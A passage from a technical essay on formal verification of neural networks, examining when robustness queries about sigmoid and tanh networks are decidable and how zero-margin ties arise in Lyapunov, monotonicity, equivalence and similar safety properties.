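holds only for u = 0. But the equations also compare inputs with the values of neurons, so the inputs have to reach the second layer unchanged. A pair of ReLU neurons can pass a value on exactly, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). A sigmoid neuron can only do so approximately, and an approximation error, however small, destroys an exact tie. The construction does work for sigmoid networks with skip connections, which feed the inputs directly into later layers as well. For ordinary layered sigmoid networks on a box, nobody has found a decision procedure for two or more hidden layers, or a proof that finding one would answer Tarski's question.

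### Checking robustness first

Checking in advance whether a query is robust would let a verifier avoid endless searches, but it is at least as hard as answering the query. If a program could detect every boundary query with ≥, it could answer yes to those and use the interval search to decide the rest, so it would be a decision procedure.

Gao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a fixed tolerance δ. Their one-sided definition of robustness counts every true statement as δ-robust, and a false one only if its δ-weakening is also false. Suppose an algorithm could tell which statements in a class are δ-robust. Truth in that class would then be decidable, because a statement that is not δ-robust must be false, and a δ-decision shows whether a δ-robust one is true. So if truth in a class is undecidable, δ-robustness is too. Conversely, if the theory is decidable, so is robustness,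 because "this statement is robust" is itself a statement in the theory.

In one of the paper's constructions, a is the sum of 2⁻ⁱ over all i such that a given computer program halts within i steps. Running the program for about n steps is enough to compute a to n binary digits. If the program never halts, a = 0, and otherwise a is positive. (The paper has these two cases reversed.) The statement −a ≥ 0 is then true with a margin of zero if the program never halts, and false with a positive margin if it does. Checking whether the statement is robust would therefore solve the halting problem.

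A network with rational weights has no such number among its parameters, and robustness for sigmoid networks may well be decidable. It is if Schanuel's conjecture holds. Asking whether the margin is at least δ doesn't help, because this only moves the ties to M = c − δ and M = c + δ. A verifier can, however, confirm afterwards that a query was robust if its bounds place M strictly above or strictly below c.

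### How rare are ties?

For a fixed network and box, M is a single number, so exactly one threshold produces a boundary query. A threshold drawn at random from a continuous distribution equals M with probability zero. If the threshold is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the margin is below ε with probability at most 2ε.

For any single network and box, the class of queries with rational thresholds is decidable, whether or not Schanuel's conjecture holds. If M is irrational, the interval search halts on all of these queries. If M is rational, a program can store the answer for that threshold and use the interval search for the others. For σ(σ(x)) on [0, 1], one of these programs is correct, but nobody has proved which. The problem is open only because one decision procedure must work for all networks.

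The probability argument doesn't show that the remaining queries are rare in practice, because a set of measure zero could contain every query that anyone ever asks. Every query that a verifier receives has rational weights and a rational threshold, and the rational numbers themselves have measure zero. The structure of a network may also make round thresholds such as 0 or 0.5 special cases.

The engineering argument of Franek and colleagues concerns which problems matter in practice, so it leaves open whether exact ties occur among rational queries.

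Number theory gives a better, though partial, reason to expect few ties. The transcendental numbers that make ties harder to prove also make many ties impossible. For example, the network σ(4x − 1) − σ(4x − 3) has a maximum of tanh(1/2) on [0, 1], which equals (e − 1)/(e + 1). If this were a rational number r, then e = (1 + r)/(1 − r) would be rational too. Since e is irrational, no rational threshold ties with this network, and the interval search halts for all of them. The maximum of a ReLU network with rational weights, by contrast, is always rational, so some rational threshold always equals it.

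Ties do occur, however. The network

N(x) = σ(x) + σ(1 − 2x)

decreases steadily on [0, 1], from about 1.23 at x = 0 to σ(1) + σ(−1) = 1 at x = 1. "Can the output be 1 or less?" is therefore a boundary query, even though nothing about the weights looks unusual.

With one hidden layer, symmetry of this kind is the only way to get a rational output at a rational input. At such an input, each neuron contributes v · σ(q), where v and q are rational. Since σ(−q) = 1 − σ(q), neurons with inputs q and −q combine into a multiple of σ(q) plus a constant, and σ(0) = 1/2. The output is rational exactly when the combined coefficient of σ(q) is zero for every positive q.

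To prove this, we can write every exp(−q) as a power of t = exp(−1/D), where D is a common denominator of the numbers q. The output becomes a combination of terms 1/(1 + tᵏ) with different positive whole numbers k. Because t is not algebraic, the output can equal a rational number only if the equation holds for every value of t, including complex ones. But the term with the largest k becomes infinite at a complex number where all the others stay finite, so its coefficient must be zero. Repeating the argument removes the remaining terms.

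This covers a maximum at a corner of the box or at any other rational point. For deeper networks, the corresponding claim depends on Schanuel's conjecture. Karimov and colleagues explain that, if the conjecture holds, every exact equality between exponential expressions follows from an algebraic relation that a program can find.

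## Which safety properties of real networks lie exactly on the boundary?

The tie in σ(x) + σ(1 − 2x) is a coincidence of its weights, but some properties produce a tie in every network that satisfies them.

A property can be written as the claim that a function D never exceeds 0 on a box, so a violation is an input in the box with D > 0. Suppose D equals 0 at some input in the box whatever the weights are. If a network violates the property, the maximum of D is positive, so the query is robust and the interval search finds a violation. If the network has the property, the maximum is exactly 0, so the query is a boundary query and the search usually can't confirm the property.

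For ReLU networks, the computable gap from the previous section still settles such queries. For sigmoid networks with two or more hidden layers, someone has to reformulate the property or prove the tie from the network's structure.

| Property | Where a tie is unavoidable | Margin if the property holds |
|---|---|---|
| Output bound | nowhere | positive, barring a coincidence |
| Local robustness at a fixed radius | nowhere | positive, barring a coincidence |
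| Local robustness at the largest safe radius | at the nearest tie between labels | zero |
| Decrease of a Lyapunov function | at the equilibrium | zero |
| Barrier condition | nowhere | positive, barring a coincidence |
| Monotonicity | where the two inputs coincide | zero |
| Equality of two networks, exact symmetry | everywhere | zero |
| Same label from two networks | on the decision boundary | zero |

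### Output bounds and local robustness

For an output bound, D is N − c, and N need not reach c. When a tie does occur by design, it mostly comes from a limit built into the network. For example, suppose a controller clips its output to [−1, 1] and the query is whether the output can exceed 1. If the output reaches the upper limit anywhere on the box, its maximum is exactly 1 and the margin is zero.

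This boundary query is harmless if the solver has a rule for the clip itself. The upper bound on every sub-box is then at most 1, and because the condition is strict, the solver can discard them all. But the problem returns if the network expresses the clip with two neurons, as ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1. For z between 2 and 2 + w, interval arithmetic then gives an upper bound of 1 + w, which stays above 1 however small the solver makes w.

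For local robustness at a fixed radius around an input x₀, D is the largest amount by which another label's score exceeds the score of x₀'s label within that radius. This difference is negative at x₀, so D need not be zero.

Local robustness needs a rule for ties. Bollig treats the label as the set of all top-scoring indices, so a new tie counts as a change of label. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, breaks ties in favor of the smallest index. If x₀ has a single top-scoring label, the two rules can disagree only when the maximum of D is exactly 0.

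*Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the property by ignoring misclassifications in which the network has little confidence. Confidence is the softmax value, which is the exponential of the winning score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. With two labels, a confidence of 80% means the scores differ by ln 4, about 1.386. If a ReLU network has rational weights, its largest score difference on a box with rational bounds is rational, so it can't equal ln 4, which is irrational.

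With more labels, Afzal and colleagues replace the exponentials with a linear test on the score differences. The test is safe but imprecise. With ten labels and a confidence threshold of 80%, an input can fail it when the network's confidence is only about 31%.

### The largest safe radius

Users often want to know how far an input x₀ can move before its label can change. Let R be the smallest distance from x₀ at which another label's score equals or exceeds the original label's. For example, if a classifier assigns label A when σ(x) > 1/2, then R = 0.1 at x₀ = 0.1. Asking whether the classifier is safe within a given radius is a robust query for every radius below R, but a boundary query at exactly R, because the scores tie there.

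A search can still approximate R by testing two radii in parallel, at one third and two thirds of the remaining interval. At most one of them equals R, so at least one query halts and removes at least a third of the interval. Simple bisection might test R itself and never return. With the parallel search, eighteen rounds shrink an interval of length 1 to less than 0.001.

This assumes that the rival label's score takes the lead just beyond R. If the score ties at R and then falls back, every radius from R up to the first real crossing gives a boundary query, and the search can approach R only from below.

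### A tanh controller at its equilibrium

Engineers prove that a controlled system settles at a desired state, its equilibrium, by finding a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and decreasing along every trajectory, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. At the equilibrium itself the system doesn't move, so V's rate of change is exactly zero, which is the boundary of the decrease condition.

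Consider a system with one state variable x, where ẋ is the rate at which x changes:

ẋ = x + u, with u = −2 tanh(x)

Without the control input u, x would run away from 0. The controller is a network with a single tanh neuron. For V(x) = x², the rate of change is

V̇ = 2x · ẋ = 2x(x − 2 tanh(x))

The property to verify is that V̇ < 0 for every x in [−1, 1] except 0. Since V̇ is the same at x and −x, we only need to check [0, 1]. The slope of V̇ is 4 tanh(x) · (x tanh(x) − 1), which is negative for 0 < x ≤ 1, so V̇ falls from 0 at x = 0 to about −1.046 at x = 1, and the property is true.

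The interval search can't confirm the condition on V̇. As with tanh(x) − tanh(2x) ≥ 0, the piece that contains 0 always remains undecided. Excluding only that point doesn't help, because V̇ still comes arbitrarily close to 0.

Any non-zero bias in the neuron also makes the property false. With a bias β, the control becomes u = −2 tanh(x + β), which is zero at x = −β. At that point V̇ is 2β², which is positive.

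The most common repair removes a ball of radius r around 0 and checks only the states with |x| ≥ r. There, V̇ is at most about −2r², so the margin is about 2r². For r = 1/1024 the margin is only 0.0000019, but the search needs only 20 pieces to cover [r, 1]. The search can discard a piece [a, b] once b < 2 tanh(a), so the pieces can grow in proportion to their distance from 0, and each halving of r adds two pieces.

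The search is this quick because the formula contains x as an explicit factor. For a general network, the bounds on a piece of width w have an error of about K · w, while the condition holds with a margin of only about x². Pieces at distance x must then be about x²/K wide, so the search needs roughly K/r pieces in one dimension and (K/r)ᵈ in d dimensions.

This repair proves that trajectories enter the ball and stay there, but not that they converge to 0. For example, with a bias of β = 0.0001, the system settles near −0.0002 instead of 0, yet it passes the same check with r = 1/1024.

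**Linearising inside the ball.** The system can be split into a linear part and a remainder:

ẋ = −x + g(x), with g(x) = 2(x − tanh(x))

The remainder is 0 at x = 0, and its slope is 2 tanh²(x). For |x| ≤ 1/2 this slope is at most 0.428, so by the mean value theorem |g(x)| ≤ 0.428 · |x|. It follows that

V̇ = −2x² + 2x · g(x) ≤ −1.14x²

The proof only had to check that the slope stays below 1, which holds with a margin of more than 0.57. The search verifies the remaining interval, [1/2, 1], in two pieces. Together the two parts prove that every trajectory starting in [−1, 1] converges to 0. The argument requires the controller's output to be exactly zero at the equilibrium and the linear part to be stable by itself.

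**Dividing out the vanishing factor.** Dividing V̇ by x² gives

V̇ / x² = 2 − 4 · tanh(x)/x

The fraction tanh(x)/x tends to 1 as x approaches 0 and falls to about 0.762 at x = 1. The quotient therefore stays between −2 and −1.046, so there is no tie, and a single bound settles all of [−1, 1]. However, a solver can't bound tanh(x)/x near 0 by ordinary interval division. It needs an extra rule, for example that the fraction lies between the smallest and largest slopes of tanh on the interval from 0 to x.

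Division also works where linearisation fails. For example, if ẋ = −x³ and V = x², the linear part is zero, but V̇ = −2x⁴, and dividing by x⁴ leaves −2.

### How published verifications treat the equilibrium

All three repairs appear in papers on neural Lyapunov functions. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) notes that the local condition may not suit a solver because it holds trivially as an equality at the origin. In practice, this equality leads to false alarms. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) reports that dReal may return a counterexample close to the origin. For example, with the tanh controller and a tolerance of δ = 0.001, the weakened condition V̇ ≥ −δ holds for all |x| up to about 0.022, so dReal may answer "δ-satisfiable" unless the excluded ball is larger than that.

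Many verifications exclude a ball around the equilibrium. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) does this when verifying networks with mixed-integer optimization. The paper states that the result can guarantee practical stability, meaning that trajectories end up near the equilibrium, but not convergence to it. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses both an excluded set and a tolerance. It checks that a function is non-negative to within δ outside the set, using bounds on the function's derivatives to tighten the bounds on its values.

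*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to check such conditions with α,β-CROWN. This verifier bounds a function between two linear functions on each sub-box and processes tens of thousands of sub-boxes at once on a GPU. Its interface accepts only strict inequalities for outputs, so a condition that becomes an equality at the equilibrium must be modified before it can be verified.

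For discrete-time systems, their example code requires the change in V at each step to be less than −0.1 · V + 10⁻⁶. The 10⁻⁶ tolerance lets V increase slightly near the equilibrium, so the condition only guarantees that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵. For continuous time, they exclude the states where V is below a small constant c₁ and prove that every trajectory enters this excluded set. They write that this "essentially" proves convergence because the set is small in practice. But the size of the set doesn't show what happens inside it, as the example of the biased tanh neuron demonstrates.

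Liu, Meng and colleagues use linearisation to prove stability near the equilibrium. They find a quadratic Lyapunov function for the linear part and use the slope of the remainder to check that it works in a region around the equilibrium. dReal then checks that the neural Lyapunov function decreases at a rate of at least ε between this region and the outer limit, and that its innermost level set lies inside the region. For an inverted pendulum with a linear controller, dReal verified the slope condition within a millisecond, which proved stability from every starting state.

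Two other papers use similar local arguments. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) expands a one-hidden-layer tanh network around the origin and bounds the remainder to prove decrease in a ball. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) linearises systems with random noise and checks the remainder with dReal.

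Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, divides out the vanishing factor and so also covers systems whose linear part is zero. The Lyapunov function has the form

H(x) = Vₚ(x) · exp(N(x) − N(0))

where N is a tanh network and Vₚ is a simpler function already known to decrease near the equilibrium. The exponential factor equals 1 at the origin, so H behaves like Vₚ there whatever the weights of N are. A direct bound proves that H decreases in a small ball, and a solver checks the shell outside it, where the divided condition must hold with a fixed margin.

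The running times below are for verification alone. Those on a laptop come from Liu, Meng and colleagues, and the others from Liu.

| System | State variables | Solver and hardware | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator (stiffness 1) | 2 | dReal, laptop | 973 |
| Two-machine power system | 2 | dReal, laptop | 3,375 |
| Network of ten oscillators | 20 | dReal, laptop | 46,611 |
| Two-machine power system | 2 | dReal, 48 parallel jobs | 1,044.80 |
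| Two-machine power system | 2 | α,β-CROWN, one H100 processor | 20.32 |
| System with a cubic leading part | 2 | dReal, 48 parallel jobs | 346.19 |
| System with a cubic leading part | 2 | α,β-CROWN, one H100 processor | 53.42 |

Liu reports the 48 jobs for the power system, and the cubic system appears to use the same set-up. The networks and verified regions differ between the two papers, and the hardware differs even within Liu's, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the solver. It does show that once a local argument covers the equilibrium, a robust query about a small tanh network can take seconds or hours. The 20-dimensional system could be verified only because it splits into two-dimensional parts.

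Dimension is a separate obstacle. Both papers studied the same ten-dimensional system. Liu, Meng and colleagues verified a small one-layer network for it in 356 seconds, but the region they certified was smaller than the one given by a quadratic function. Liu used a network with three layers of 256 neurons and could only check it by sampling. About half of roughly a million random points lay in the proposed region, and all of those satisfied the divided condition with a margin of at least 0.01. Liu describes this as numerical evidence, not a certificate.

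### Barrier conditions

A barrier function h proves safety instead of convergence. It is positive inside a safe set and zero on its edge, and trajectories never leave the set if the rate of change of h satisfies ḣ ≥ −αh for some α > 0. At an equilibrium inside the set, ḣ is 0 and −αh is negative, so the condition holds with a margin of αh, while the Lyapunov condition has no margin there.

For the tanh controller with the safe set |x| ≤ 1, one can take h = 1 − x² and α = 1. The condition becomes

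1 − 3x² + 4x · tanh(x) ≥ 0

The left side is at least 1 on [−1, 1], so the query is robust without removing anything. A tie can still occur if a trajectory runs along the edge of the safe set, where h and ḣ are both zero.

### Monotonicity

Regulators in credit scoring and insurance may require that a risk score never falls when a risk factor rises. For the i-th input, the property is

for all x and x′ in B: if x′ equals x except that xᵢ′ ≥ xᵢ, then N(x) ≤ N(x′)

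Wurm calls monotonicity "inherently non-strict". Here D is N(x) − N(x′), which is 0 whenever x′ = x, so every monotone network gives a boundary query and every non-monotone network gives a robust one.

Wurm argues that exact monotonicity checking for networks with the usual sigmoidal activations is at least as hard as deciding whether a polynomial condition holds for all real numbers. Wurm thinks this is why existing checkers either handle only piecewise linear models or give up completeness. There may be a simpler reason. The margin is zero when x = x′, so even for a tiny sigmoid network, a checker that compares bounds on N(x) and N(x′) can't finish if the network is monotone.

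The usual fix is again to divide. If x′ exceeds x by t in the i-th input, then (N(x′) − N(x))/t is the average slope between them, so it is enough to show that the slope is never negative. The slope of a sigmoid network is also interval-computable, because σ′ = σ(1 − σ) and the chain rule combines the derivatives of the layers.

For example, N(x) = σ(2x) − σ(x) on [0, 1] has slope 2σ′(2x) − σ′(x), which falls from 0.25 at x = 0 to about 0.0134 at x = 1. The query "Can the slope be negative?" is robustly false with a margin of about 0.0134, so the interval search proves that N is monotone.

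This repair does not cover monotone networks whose slope reaches zero. If the network ignores the i-th input, the slope is zero everywhere, and only inspecting the weights can settle the query. One can also allow a slope as low as −ε, which gives a margin of at least ε whenever the network is monotone. This guarantee is weaker, because the score may fall by up to ε per unit increase in the input.

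Another option is to make the network monotone by construction. If all its weights are non-negative and its activations are non-decreasing, each layer preserves order and so does the whole network. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) keeps the weights non-negative by taking their absolute values. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) uses such networks as barrier functions, which its method requires to be monotone. Monotonicity then needs no numerical check, but the restriction excludes useful networks. For example, it excludes σ(2x) − σ(x), which is monotone on [0, 1] but has a negative output weight.

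Monotonicity queries also occur in industry. *veriFIRE* (2026) checks a wildfire detector by placing a target in a background image and varying only the target's intensity. A linear layer in front of the detector turns the intensity into an image, so each query has one input regardless of the number of pixels. The slope check would then be one-dimensional too.

The same tie affects a stability condition called contraction, which requires any two nearby trajectories to approach each other. Li, Zhong and colleagues state it as a strict inequality between a state x and a shifted state x + s, where s ranges over a box containing 0. At s = 0 both sides are zero, so no system can satisfy the condition as written. A condition on the slope of the dynamics removes the tie, but it requires the dynamics to be differentiable, a requirement their formulation was meant to avoid.

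### Networks that should agree

A company that replaces a large network N₁ with a smaller one N₂ may want proof that they are equivalent:

for all x in B: N₁(x) = N₂(x)

Here D is |N₁(x) − N₂(x)|. If the networks are equivalent, D is zero on the whole box, so removing a small region can't eliminate the tie.

For example, tanh(x) and 2σ(2x) − 1 are the same function, which can be proved in one line by writing both in terms of exp(2x). On a piece of [0, 1] of width w, interval arithmetic shows only that they differ by at most w, apart from rounding. Dividing [0, 1] into 100 equal pieces therefore gives a bound of 0.01, and 1,000 pieces give 0.001, but no number of pieces is enough to prove that the two are equal.

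Allowing a tolerance, |N₁(x) − N₂(x)| ≤ ε, makes the equivalence query robust unless the networks' largest difference is exactly ε. Equivalent networks then satisfy it with a margin of ε. But errors can accumulate over successive replacements. If N₂ is within ε of N₁, and N₃ is within ε of N₂, then N₃ may differ from N₁ by as much as 2ε.

For classifiers, Bollig requires only that both networks give the same label. This still forces a tie between scores if the region contains inputs with different labels. With two labels, let a(x) and b(x) be the first label's score minus the second's in N₁ and N₂ respectively. If the labels always agree, a and b have the same sign everywhere and must reach zero at the same inputs. Separately trained networks would hardly ever satisfy this. A more useful requirement is that N₂ gives the same label as N₁ wherever N₁'s scores differ by at least ε, which excludes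 the inputs closest to the decision boundary.

Bollig's fairness property has the same form. It compares a network's decisions on two applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature, such as gender, and requires them to be the same. On a region that contains both approvals and refusals, this means the decision boundary must not depend on gender. A network that ignores gender therefore gives a boundary query, while one whose decision boundary shifts even slightly with gender gives a robust violation.

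Wurm treats privacy similarly. Exact non-interference requires the output to be independent of the secret inputs, and an equivalence checker can decide it by comparing two copies of the network that share only the public inputs. Wurm calls this the wrong requirement for a trained model. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the network will fail the requirement, "typically by a margin far too small to matter". Such queries are robust, but the answer is useless and may take a long time to find.

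Users want the output not to depend appreciably on the secret. Wurm's formal version of this requirement adds an alternation between "for all" and "there exists". A simpler version duplicates the secret inputs and bounds the difference between the two copies' outputs by ε, which is an ordinary inequality query. If the network must ignore the secret exactly, the simplest solution is to remove that input.

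### Symmetry and duplicated outputs

A symmetry compares a network with itself on transformed inputs. Bollig's example is a network that predicts votes from the ages of people in a group, where the order of the people should not matter:

for every x and every reordering π: N(x) = N(π(x))

If reordering the inputs never changes the output, the difference between the two outputs is zero everywhere, as with equivalent networks. The formula covers all m! reorderings of m inputs, but it is enough to check swaps of neighbouring inputs, because these can produce every reordering. Ten inputs therefore need 9 comparisons instead of 3,628,800, provided that the box allows the same interval for each input. If each comparison holds only up to ε, the outputs may differ by as much as 45ε when ten inputs are reversed, because the reversal takes 45 swaps.

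It is easier to build the symmetry in. Sorting the inputs before they enter the network makes the output independent of their order. For a steering controller u that should treat left and right alike, (u(x) − u(−x))/2 satisfies the symmetry exactly, for any weights. This doubles the computation needed to run the controller and slightly changes its behaviour, so one has to verify the other properties on the new version.

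Local robustness normally has no ties, but duplicated outputs cause them. Suppose a developer splits the label "vehicle" into "car" and "truck" and starts both output neurons with the same weights. Until further training separates them, the two scores are equal on every input. If a verifier checks whether any other label can match the score for "car", the answer is yes at every radius. Under Bollig's rule, the label is the set containing both, and the classifier may still be locally robust.

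Merging the two labels before verification removes the tie. So does verifying the top-k robustness that Afzal and colleagues describe, which requires the set of the k highest-scoring labels to stay the same. With k = 2, the margin depends on how far "car" and "truck" score above the third label. With either change, verification no longer guarantees which of the two labels the network chooses.

ReLU neurons in the output layer can have a similar effect, since several scores may be exactly zero over a whole region. Sigmoid outputs don't tie in this way, because σ is strictly increasing.

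### Margins in practice

Nobody appears to have published the distribution of margins across a set of benchmark queries, so the belief that near-ties are rare rests on arguments, such as the measure-zero and engineering arguments, rather than measurements.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) comes closest to a method for measuring margins. It identifies a small positive margin as a basic source of difficulty and estimates the margin as the smallest score difference among sampled inputs, some chosen near the edge of the region. The samples may miss the worst input, so the estimate can be too large but never too small, and the paper treats it as an indicator rather than a certificate. A proved lower bound on the score difference would bound the true margin from below.

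Timeouts are a poor substitute for such measurements, since many inputs or a steep network can also cause them.

Some margins are also likely to be small because of how the properties were chosen. Liu, Meng and colleagues report the largest regions they could verify, so verification would have failed on a slightly larger region, either because the property is false there or because the solver couldn't prove it. The same happens when someone increases the radius of a local robustness query until the verifier fails. The measure-zero argument assumes that the threshold is chosen independently of the network's extreme value, but searching for the strongest provable claim moves the threshold towards that value.

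## When does undecidability survive robustness?

The interval search decides robust queries about inequalities, on a bounded box, for a network that runs once. It doesn't cover equations, because interval bounds never prove that a function is exactly zero, or unbounded inputs, because halving an infinite region always leaves an infinite piece. It also doesn't cover a network that feeds its output back into its input for an unlimited number of steps. Other methods decide many robust cases in these settings, but a margin alone no longer guarantees an answer.

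### Proving that an equation has a solution

At an equilibrium, no state variable changes, which gives one equation per variable. The stability proofs in the previous section assumed an equilibrium at 0. For a trained controller with non-zero biases, any equilibrium is usually elsewhere, at a point nobody can write down exactly, so its existence also needs a proof.

With one state variable, a change of sign is enough. The biased tanh controller from the previous section gives

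ẋ = f(x) = x − 2 tanh(x + 0.0001)

On [−0.001, 0.001], f falls from about 0.0008 at the left end to about −0.0012 at the right end. As with the equation x − 1 = 0 earlier, the change of sign proves that f has a zero in between, and f would still have one after any continuous change of less than 0.0008. On the wider interval [−0.88, 0.88], f is about 0.53 in size at both ends, which shows that the model can change by much more before the equilibrium might disappear, though the narrow interval locates the equilibrium more precisely.

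The topological degree extends this test to n equations in n unknowns. It is an integer that depends only on the values of the function f on the edge of a region, and it is defined only if f is never zero there. For one unknown, the degree is 0 if f has the same sign at both ends, 1 if the sign changes from minus to plus, and −1 if it changes from plus to minus. For two unknowns, f assigns an arrow to each point, and the degree is the net number of counterclockwise turns the arrow makes as the point goes once counterclockwise around the edge.

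For example, take an upside-down pendulum with position p and velocity v, in suitable units, balanced by a single tanh neuron:

ṗ = v

v̇ = p − 2 tanh(p + v + 0.1)

Let p and v range from −1/2 to 1/2, and follow the arrow (ṗ, v̇) around this square:

- In the middle of the right side it is about (0, −0.57), which points down.
- Along the top ṗ = 1/2, so it points to the right.
- In the middle of the left side it is about (0, 0.26), which points up.
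- Along the bottom ṗ = −1/2, so it points to the left.

The arrow makes one full turn, so the degree is 1. If the square contained no equilibrium, we could shrink the loop to a point without meeting a zero arrow, and the number of turns would stay at 1. But the arrow barely moves around a tiny loop, so it can't make a full turn. The pendulum therefore has an equilibrium in the square. It lies near p = −0.2. On the edge, the larger component of the arrow is always more than 0.09, so changing each right-hand side by up to 0.09 can't remove the equilibrium.

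Franek and colleagues prove that in any dimension, if the degree is not 0, every continuous function that differs from f by less than the smallest size of f on the edge has a zero inside. They also prove a converse, that every robust solution lies in some region on which the degree is not 0, so the test can detect all of them. The solution of x² = 0 on [−1, 1] has degree 0, and adding any positive constant removes it. The pair u² − v² = 0 and 2uv = 0 has degree 2, because its arrow turns twice as the point goes once around the origin, so its solution there is robust. Borsuk's theorem, a strong existence test from interval computation, can't detect this solution because it applies only where the degree is odd.

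The quasi-decision procedure for equations and inequalities works as follows:

1. Cover the box with a grid. If interval bounds show that no piece can contain a solution, answer no.
2. Merge neighbouring pieces if f might be zero on the face between them. Drop any piece on which f might be zero at the edge of the whole box.
3. Compute the degree on each remaining piece. If it is not 0 and every inequality holds strictly throughout the piece, answer yes.
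4. Otherwise, halve the grid width and start again.

It can settle, for instance, whether the pendulum has an equilibrium with p ≤ −0.1.

The degree can also be used with the neuron-by-neuron encoding, even though a network with m inputs then has m more unknowns than equations. If a violation has a positive margin, some input with rational coordinates also causes a violation. Fixing the inputs at that point leaves one equation per neuron, and this system has degree 1 because each equation determines a neuron's value from the values before it. A program can try all rational inputs in turn while it searches for a proof of safety on a grid. This settles every query with a positive margin in this encoding, as long as the neurons' intervals leave some room around their values.

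### More unknowns than equations

Fixing some of the unknowns doesn't always work. Consider three equations in four unknowns between −1 and 1:

2(ac + bd) = 0

2(bc − ad) = 0

a² + b² − c² − d² = 0

The only solution is a = b = c = d = 0. If we fix one unknown at a nonzero value, no solution remains. If we fix it at 0, the other three unknowns have a solution of degree 0, which an arbitrarily small perturbation can remove. But the full system keeps a solution under every perturbation smaller than 1. This is because the three left-hand sides form the Hopf map on the unit sphere in four dimensions, and every continuous extension of this map to the inside of the sphere has a zero.

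Franek and Krcal turned this idea into a complete test. Where f is not zero, it points in some direction. A solution survives every perturbation of size α exactly when the directions of f on the set where |f| = α can't be extended continuously over the set where |f| ≤ α. Checking this for two equations reduces to counting turns, but more equations require homotopy theory, the part of topology that studies continuous deformation, where some extension problems are undecidable.

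The results concern piecewise linear functions whose domain can be any shape built from finitely many simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts). They depend on the number of equations n and the dimension of the domain.

| Equations | Dimension of the domain | Does the solution survive perturbations of a given size? |
|---|---|---|
| n = 1, or n even | any | decidable |
| n odd, at least 3 | at most 2n − 3 | decidable |
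| n odd, at least 3 | 2n − 2 or more | undecidable |

The theorem proves undecidability in every dimension from 2n − 2 up, but only for odd n, a condition the abstract omits. In these cases, no algorithm can always choose a true statement from "the robustness radius is above 0" and "the robustness radius is below 1". The proof uses domains with complicated holes, and the problem is still open for equations alone on a box. If the system may also include an inequality, the inequality can define a complicated domain inside a box, and the problem is undecidable for every odd n from 3 up. Three equations and one inequality in nine unknowns are enough, because every four-dimensional complex fits into nine-dimensional space.

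Inequalities cause no difficulty in the decidable range up to 2n − 3. Franek and Krcal test the equations only on the part of the domain where each inequality holds by a margin of α. Close piecewise linear approximations can replace functions such as exp, with a small error in α. A neuron-by-neuron encoding with at least three more neurons than inputs is therefore in the decidable range, even with its output condition.

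An image classifier with 784 inputs and 101 neurons is outside that range, because its encoding has 101 equations and 885 unknowns. But this doesn't make verifying it undecidable, because the thresholds cover all functions with these dimensions, and a network's equations are much simpler than the hardest of these functions. Fixing the inputs or substituting the neurons' formulas still works.

To fall in the undecidable range, a network question must ask for several exact equalities between outputs. One example is whether some input satisfying a further condition gives four labels exactly the same score, and whether such a tie would survive every small perturbation. This is a system of three equations and an inequality. ReLU networks can compute every piecewise linear function, so no algorithm answers this question in general for networks with nine or more inputs. None of the safety properties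 in the previous section has this form. They are inequalities once the neurons have been substituted, and an equilibrium has as many equations as unknowns.

Franek and colleagues used the undecidability result to show that their theorem can't be extended to arbitrary numbers of equations and unknowns. They proved that no quasi-decision procedure exists for such systems, even with one inequality and unknowns between 0 and 1, if the procedure can access the functions only by requesting interval bounds on boxes.

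Suppose such a procedure exists and receives slightly wider bounds than necessary. If it halted on a non-robust formula, it would have requested only finitely many bounds, and some perturbation with the opposite truth value would fit within all of them. The procedure would then give both formulas the same answer, which would be wrong for one of them. It therefore halts only on robust formulas and confirms every robustly true one. A second program can list simple perturbations and stop when one makes the formula false. Running both in parallel would always establish either that the robustness radius is above 0 or that it is below 1, which no algorithm can do.

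The condition on interval bounds matters because a program that can read a piecewise linear function's values at the corners of its pieces can decide the formula exactly with linear programming. Truth is therefore decidable for these functions, although robustness is not. δ-robustness, by contrast, is decidable whenever truth is, because it only shifts each inequality by a constant. Here a perturbation can be any continuous function, and a first-order statement about real numbers can't range over functions. Franek and colleagues leave open whether their theorem holds without the condition, though they can replace it with a requirement that the procedure never halt on a non-robust formula. So the theorem limits solvers that access a network only through interval bounds, but it doesn't rule out solvers that also use the formulas.

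### Inputs without bounds

The query "Can σ(x) reach 1?" has no margin on the whole real line, as on the half-line earlier. Substituting s = σ(x) turns the line into the interval 0 < s < 1 and the query into s ≥ 1. Adding the two endpoints gives a box, but then s = 1 is a violation and the query is a boundary query. It still has no margin, because a change of variables can't create one.

It does help when the least upper bound of the output differs from the threshold. For example, σ(4x − 1) − σ(4x − 3) never reaches 0.5 for real x. The output tends to 0 at both ends of the line, so it extends continuously to the closed interval 0 ≤ s ≤ 1, and its maximum is still about 0.462. The search needed 8 pieces for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and needs only two more for the rest of the line, because the upper bound is about 0.269 both for x ≤ 0 and for x ≥ 1.

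With two inputs, the search can fail. The sum σ(x − y) + σ(y − x) is always 1, so it can't reach 1.5, and the margin is 0.5. But even when x and y are both large, their difference can be anything, so interval arithmetic bounds the sum only between 0 and 2 on every region x ≥ a, y ≥ a. The search can't discard any of these regions. Using the difference x − y as the variable solves the problem.

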